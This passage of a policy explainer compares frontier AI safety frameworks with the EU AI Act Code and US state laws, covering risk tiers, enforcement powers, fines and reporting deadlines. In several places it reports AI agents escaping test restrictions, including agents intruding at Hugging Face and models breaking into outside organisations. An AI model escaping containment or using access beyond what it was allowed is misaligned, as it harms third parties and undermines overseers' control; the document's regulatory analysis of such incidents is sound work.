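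OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail, since it describes the public document as a summary and signatories must give the AI Office access to their full frameworks. Others share OpenAI's difficulty. CADE reports that the task force also discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

OpenAI's definition is narrower than the Code's in one respect. It mentions influence operations and election interference but not the deception of "high-stakes decision-makers", so the earlier example of a misled central bank governor fits it less clearly.

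xAI's framework has separate passages on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none on manipulation. Its one-sentence description of the risk matches Google's almost word for word. The company writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the document doesn't contain any. California requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds, which is difficult to do without stating one.

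### The same model under different tiers

Suppose a model substantially helps a well-funded team of experts mass-produce a known and very dangerous pathogen, but gives beginners little help. Three companies could classify it differently:

- At Meta, the risk would be "high", because one of its scenarios describes a highly skilled and well-resourced group producing such a weapon. Meta could deploy the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower.
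- At OpenAI, the model seems to belong in the lowest tier, which includes models that lower barriers for experts. The second tier concerns help for novices, and the third covers new threats or fully automated production.
- At Google, the model might not reach either published CBRN level, because both concern people with low or medium resources.

California's definition covers expert-level help with a biological weapon no matter who receives it, so OpenAI and Google would have to consider this risk even if a model stayed below their thresholds for extra safeguards.

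Developers give nuclear and radiological weapons less attention than biological ones. OpenAI names them but builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and says it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Meta's framework leaves both kinds out of its weapons category. Unless Meta covers them in another document, it omits some of the weapons risks in the state laws.

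OpenAI's framework also paraphrases the states' threshold too narrowly. It refers to more than 50 "fatalities", while the statutes count both deaths and serious injuries. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 300 would meet the legal threshold but not OpenAI's. This may not affect OpenAI's assessments, because its definition "includes" risks of more than 50 fatalities and can cover other risks too.

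Meta's framework is broader than the state laws in at least one area, because it covers large-scale scams that cause significant financial loss even if they develop over time. It might therefore cover the earlier example of a model that tricks 600,000 people over eight months, which may fall outside California's single-incident rule.

Companies assess loss of control in different ways. Google sets one level for models so stealthy and aware of their surroundings that the company can't rule out their undermining human control. It sets separate levels for AI that speeds up or automates AI research, which the Code's drafters had merged into loss of control. Meta looks at whether staff could lose the ability to evaluate a model before release or to monitor it afterwards.

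Meta's definition of loss of control also requires that people "cannot feasibly regain" control, a condition the Code doesn't include. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face escaped their restrictions for days, but the company later stopped them. That incident could count as a loss of control under the Code, but not under Meta's definition.

None of the five companies gives discrimination or privacy its own category in these frameworks. xAI mentions that its four risks could affect fundamental rights. Anthropic studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity separately from the risks in its compliance framework. The companies may have considered harm to rights in the Code's open search and decided that it wasn't systemic, but they don't explain such a decision in their public frameworks.

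### When competitors' models make a risk acceptable

Google measures how much help a model gives compared with a world without generative AI. This avoids making each new model look harmless next to the previous one. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other companies' models can already do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google considers its own release likely to add little risk.

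That can be correct for a single release. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, one more model may change little. But every company can use the same argument. Suppose five companies release equally dangerous models, and each justifies its release by citing the other four. Each release adds little risk, but criminals now have five models to choose from, and removing any one of them would make no difference.

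The Code's relief for similar models is stricter than Google's rule, because its conditions usually rule out using a competitor's closed model as the reference. Those conditions don't apply directly to Google's rule, which is a separate part of Google's acceptance criteria. Google would still have to justify to the AI Office why its own model's risks are acceptable.

Google's framework also differs from the Code on internal use. For misuse risks, it requires an acceptable level of remaining risk only before external deployment, because Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by staff. Measure 4.2 of the Code also covers development and use. Google could argue that its judgement about staff is an assessment of internal risk, but the framework doesn't require Google to repeat that assessment for each model.

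Some developers' public commitments on testing are weaker than the Code's requirements. The Code normally requires signatories to arrange outside tests, but OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year and requires evaluations before public release, while the Code requires the full process before each new model goes on the market.

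### Reports on individual models

A framework describes what a company plans to do, so regulators and the public need a report on a particular model to find out what the company did for it.

Under the Code, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report before release. The report must contain all test results that help explain the systemic risks, an account of how the company ran and scored the tests, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use these samples to notice, for instance, that a model scored zero on a hacking task because its software crashed.

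The summaries that California requires are less detailed and don't have to include samples.

Meta's framework commits the company to more than California requires. For each risk area, its reports are supposed to give the model's risk level, the test methods and results, the safeguards, and the reasons for release. They should also compare the model with similar ones and, where possible, with human experts. If Meta removes information, it will explain why as far as it can. Meta has published a report of this kind for its model Muse Spark.

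Meta rates a model's risk before safeguards, then judges the risk that remains with them in place to decide whether to release it. A "high" first rating therefore doesn't by itself mean that Meta released a dangerous product. A "moderate" rating for the remaining risk is only as credible as the tests of the safeguards. Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk assign the first rating, and either of them can approve the release.

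### Comparing and grading companies

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code's rules on finding risks with the practices of eight companies. It names a safety framework for five of them but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A companion document, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), makes the same comparison for decisions to proceed. At least four of the five frameworks have changed since those comparisons. METR (2025) drafted an example framework that marks which parts come from the Code, to show what a company following the Code might write.

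These comparisons show what companies have promised, but not whether they ran good tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers company practice more broadly, with reviewers grading companies in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

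An overall grade also reflects things like technical research, so a failing grade doesn't prove that a company broke the Code or a state law. Signing the Code doesn't guarantee a good grade either. Meta hasn't signed but rose from sixth place to fourth, ahead of xAI and Mistral, which have both signed the safety chapter.

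## Who enforces these duties, and what remains unclear?

In the EU, the Commission's AI Office enforces the duties on systemic risk, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, New York and Illinois, only the state attorney general can seek penalties. By early December 2026, the Commission had questioned dozens of companies but had not announced formal proceedings or fines. It is still unclear how far a provider must look for systemic risks beyond the four listed in the Code.

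### The Commission's powers, step by step

The AI Office has sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models, so a French or German regulator can't fine a provider under Article 55 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its formal powers only when these aren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

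The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. According to its *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

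If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, the group of independent experts that advises the office. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for the model's weights and the same access as the provider's own employees, and to ask the provider to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. A provider therefore can't satisfy such a request by offering only the public chatbot with its filters in place.

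The next step is to request changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and a representative in the EU
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

The first item omits Article 55. If a provider never tested its model for CBRN risk, the Commission could fine it but could not use this item to order the missing tests. It could use the second item only after evaluating the model and finding a serious concern. The third is subject only to the general condition that a measure must be "necessary and appropriate", but withdrawing a model because of incomplete paperwork would be hard to defend. A more likely solution is negotiation, in which a provider can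 offer commitments on a systemic risk and the Commission can make them binding.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not granted.

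### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for fining a provider: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

For a company with €200 million in turnover, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum fine is the higher figure of €15 million. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.2 billion. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. Article 101 doesn't support this, because it applies the same maximum to all four grounds for fines.

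Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years after a violation ends to impose a fine. However, each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

### The first requests, in August 2026

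The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post published that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, and quoted in AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

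One set of questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and how companies monitor their models after release. The other covered copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen said about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but Virkkunen's figures fit better with the total of just over 30 that the Commission confirmed.

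The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title is misleading because Article 91 requires companies to answer requests about general-purpose models, and Article 101 allows fines for not answering. By contrast, Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, although they can be liable for a misleading answer.

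### What followed by December

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall picture.

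Anthropic's case resembles the intrusion at Hugging Face. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during tests after a testing partner mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. It also reports that both companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

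Any such case would test whether the Act covers models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during tests but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

Article 2(8) offers little support for that legal test. It exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and the exemption doesn't end when something goes wrong. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but neither company meant to run such a test. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which covers systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. If companies never had to consider risks before release, the word "development" would add very little. The companies can reply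 that the exemption limits the whole Act, including Article 55.

### Who does the work

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. Its compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

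Evaluating one model for the four specified risks would take the office 400 working days, or nearly two years of one person's time, if five people worked on each risk for the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate. The office could not do this for every new model from ten companies.

The office can get help from outside. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel has 60 members, and the office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models, and cites Pour Demain's recommendation for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that, given the shortage, the office should instead concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

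### Could the AI Office penalise a provider that found only the four risks?

Suppose a provider thoroughly tests its model for CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, but assesses no other risks. A year later, researchers find that the model makes hundreds of thousands of users emotionally dependent on it.

If the provider signed the Code, much depends on what it did before it stopped. Even if it ran the Code's three-step search, considered emotional dependence, and recorded why it thought older models were just as harmful, the AI Office could argue that the provider misread the definition of systemic risk, since following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. But the office would have to show that the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, which is the most disputed part of the definition. It would also have to show intent or negligence.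 A provider that followed a Commission-approved procedure and kept honest records has a good defense against that charge. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

The answer changes if the signatory never ran the search, or ran it and ignored 900 complaints from users' families. The company couldn't be fined just for breaking the Code, because Article 101 refers to breaches of the Act. But it would lose its main evidence of compliance and struggle to deny negligence after skipping a step it had promised to take.

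A provider that hasn't signed never promised to run that search. It could argue that it tested the four risks independent experts considered most important, and that the Commission shouldn't fine anyone under a definition so vague that lawyers can't agree on it. EU law requires rules that carry penalties to be reasonably clear.

The AI Office would have a strong reply, because Article 55 requires providers to assess "possible systemic risks" and doesn't limit them to four. Recital 110 mentions others, and the Commission named threats to fundamental rights shortly before its powers began. A company can't know that there are no other systemic risks unless it has looked, and the vague definition is a weaker excuse for not looking than for reaching the wrong conclusion. On this argument, failing to look is the infringement, so the office doesn't have to prove that the company missed anything.

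A non-signatory that did look, using a sensible method of its own, is in a similar position to the careful signatory. But it would have to explain its method from the beginning, and Christoph notes that the Commission tells non-signatories in its guidelines to expect more requests for information. The non-signatory might also dispute some of what the Commission asks for. According to ECO, Virkkunen described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave, but the detailed duty to use outside experts comes from the Code.

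So the AI Office could probably penalise either provider for not searching, but would find it much harder to penalise either for a careful search with a debatable result. Until the Commission or the Court decides a case, providers have no precedent for how thorough the search must be, such as whether it is enough for two people to read incident reports for a week.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing standards that providers partly set for themselves. Providers decide what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices so that outsiders can compare them. Signatories must justify their main decisions to the AI Office, so the claim that nobody compels providers to disclose such decisions is too strong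 in their case. But those justifications are mostly confidential, and each company can organise them differently.

### Penalties and deadlines in the states

California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The statute lists four kinds of violation: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and not following the developer's own framework. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

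These amounts are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.0025% of that revenue, while the EU maximum would be $1.2 billion. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the statute has no rule for counting violations. If a company skips a promised test on three models, that might be one violation or three.

California's penalty clause also covers only large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, but the clause sets no penalty for failing to report them.

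In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York, developers must report to the state within 72 hours. Signatories to the EU Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

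On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. If all these rules had applied and the incident had been reportable under each, OpenAI would have had to report it by 23 July in New York, 25 July under the Code and 4 August in California. California's period starts when the incident is discovered, so a company with poor monitoring gets a later deadline than one that notices at once.

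### The ban on misleading statements

California prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

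Suppose a company announces that outside experts tested its model for biological risks, when two contractors spent an afternoon with the public version. The attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading even though it was literally true. A company that announced nothing would face no such claim. The ban on misleading statements penalizes exaggeration, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend saying less.

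### Breaking one's own rules

Most serious breaches of the state laws will probably be cases where a company doesn't follow its own framework. If company A promises 20 days of testing for cyberattack risks and does 12, it has broken the law. Company B, which promises "appropriate testing" and does three days, probably hasn't broken the law, although it tested its model for a quarter as long as company A did.

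Critics object that these laws set no minimum. The laws do require a framework to cover ten topics, so one that omits internal use, for example, doesn't comply. But a developer can cover every topic and still choose a threshold that no realistic model would reach.

Supporters can reply that publication itself puts pressure on companies. Customers, journalists and rival companies can read a weak framework, and a company that weakens its framework has to publish the change and its reasons. A fixed minimum might also become outdated. A law written in 2024 could have required tests that all current models pass or all fail, and California has no agency with the staff to rewrite such tests every few months.

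This reply explains why legislators left particular tests out of the statute, but it is a less convincing reason for having no general standard. The EU Code requires methods that are "at least state of the art", a standard that changes as methods improve. A state could adopt the same words without listing any tests, though its attorney general would then need experts to prove that a company fell short.

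The annual audits in Illinois will add a check from 2028. An auditor could discover that company A stopped after 12 days, which outsiders might never learn. Company B's three days are harder to judge, because an auditor has little to compare them with. Audits will therefore be most useful for developers that have made specific promises.

### Alleged breaches of California's law

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had treated the model as having "high" cyber capability, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required those safeguards for such a model.

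OpenAI denied the breach. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and it believed this model lacked the second. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

The dispute shows the problem with enforcing a framework that the company wrote itself. If a court read every ambiguity in the developer's favour, developers would benefit from writing vaguely. A court could instead read the framework as an ordinary reader would have understood it when the company released the model. Only the attorney general can bring a case to settle this, so the Midas Project's claim remains an allegation.

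Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the intrusion at Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the incident, he could examine whether the company followed its framework while testing the models. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that OpenAI breached a duty.

### Can the federal government override the state laws?

Under the US Constitution, a federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, but a presidential order doesn't. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 therefore relies on indirect pressure, including a task force to sue states and a threat to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome.

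To overturn SB 53, the task force would have to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. It could argue that California is regulating business in other states, but this would be difficult because the Supreme Court in 2023 upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. A free speech argument may be stronger, since SB 53 requires companies to publish their views on risk. The order has not displaced SB 53, which was still in force in early December 2026.

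The greater threat comes from Congress, where section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would limit state rules for frontier developers. This could remove duplication but also leave gaps. For example, Illinois would require a developer earning $900 million a year to hire an auditor from 2028. The same developer would be too small for the federal bill's outside assessments, which apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. If section 9 displaced the Illinois audit, the developer would not have to undergo any outside review.

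The bill would also go further than the state laws by letting the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a company's AI development. California's penalty clause allows only monetary penalties, so the attorney general can't use it to stop a dangerous release.

The closest equivalent is the EU's interim measures, which the Commission can take when there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, with no minimum number of victims. The American secretary wouldn't need an infringement, but would need an imminent catastrophic risk, which has high thresholds for casualties and damage. If AI agents escaped from a test and were copying private data from a software company, the Commission might be able to act on the damage already under way, while the secretary would have to show that much worse harm was imminent.

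Neither the preemption clause nor the emergency power was law in early December 2026. The bill lapses if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in early January. A reintroduced bill based on Representative Trahan's revised outline might override less state law than the July version.
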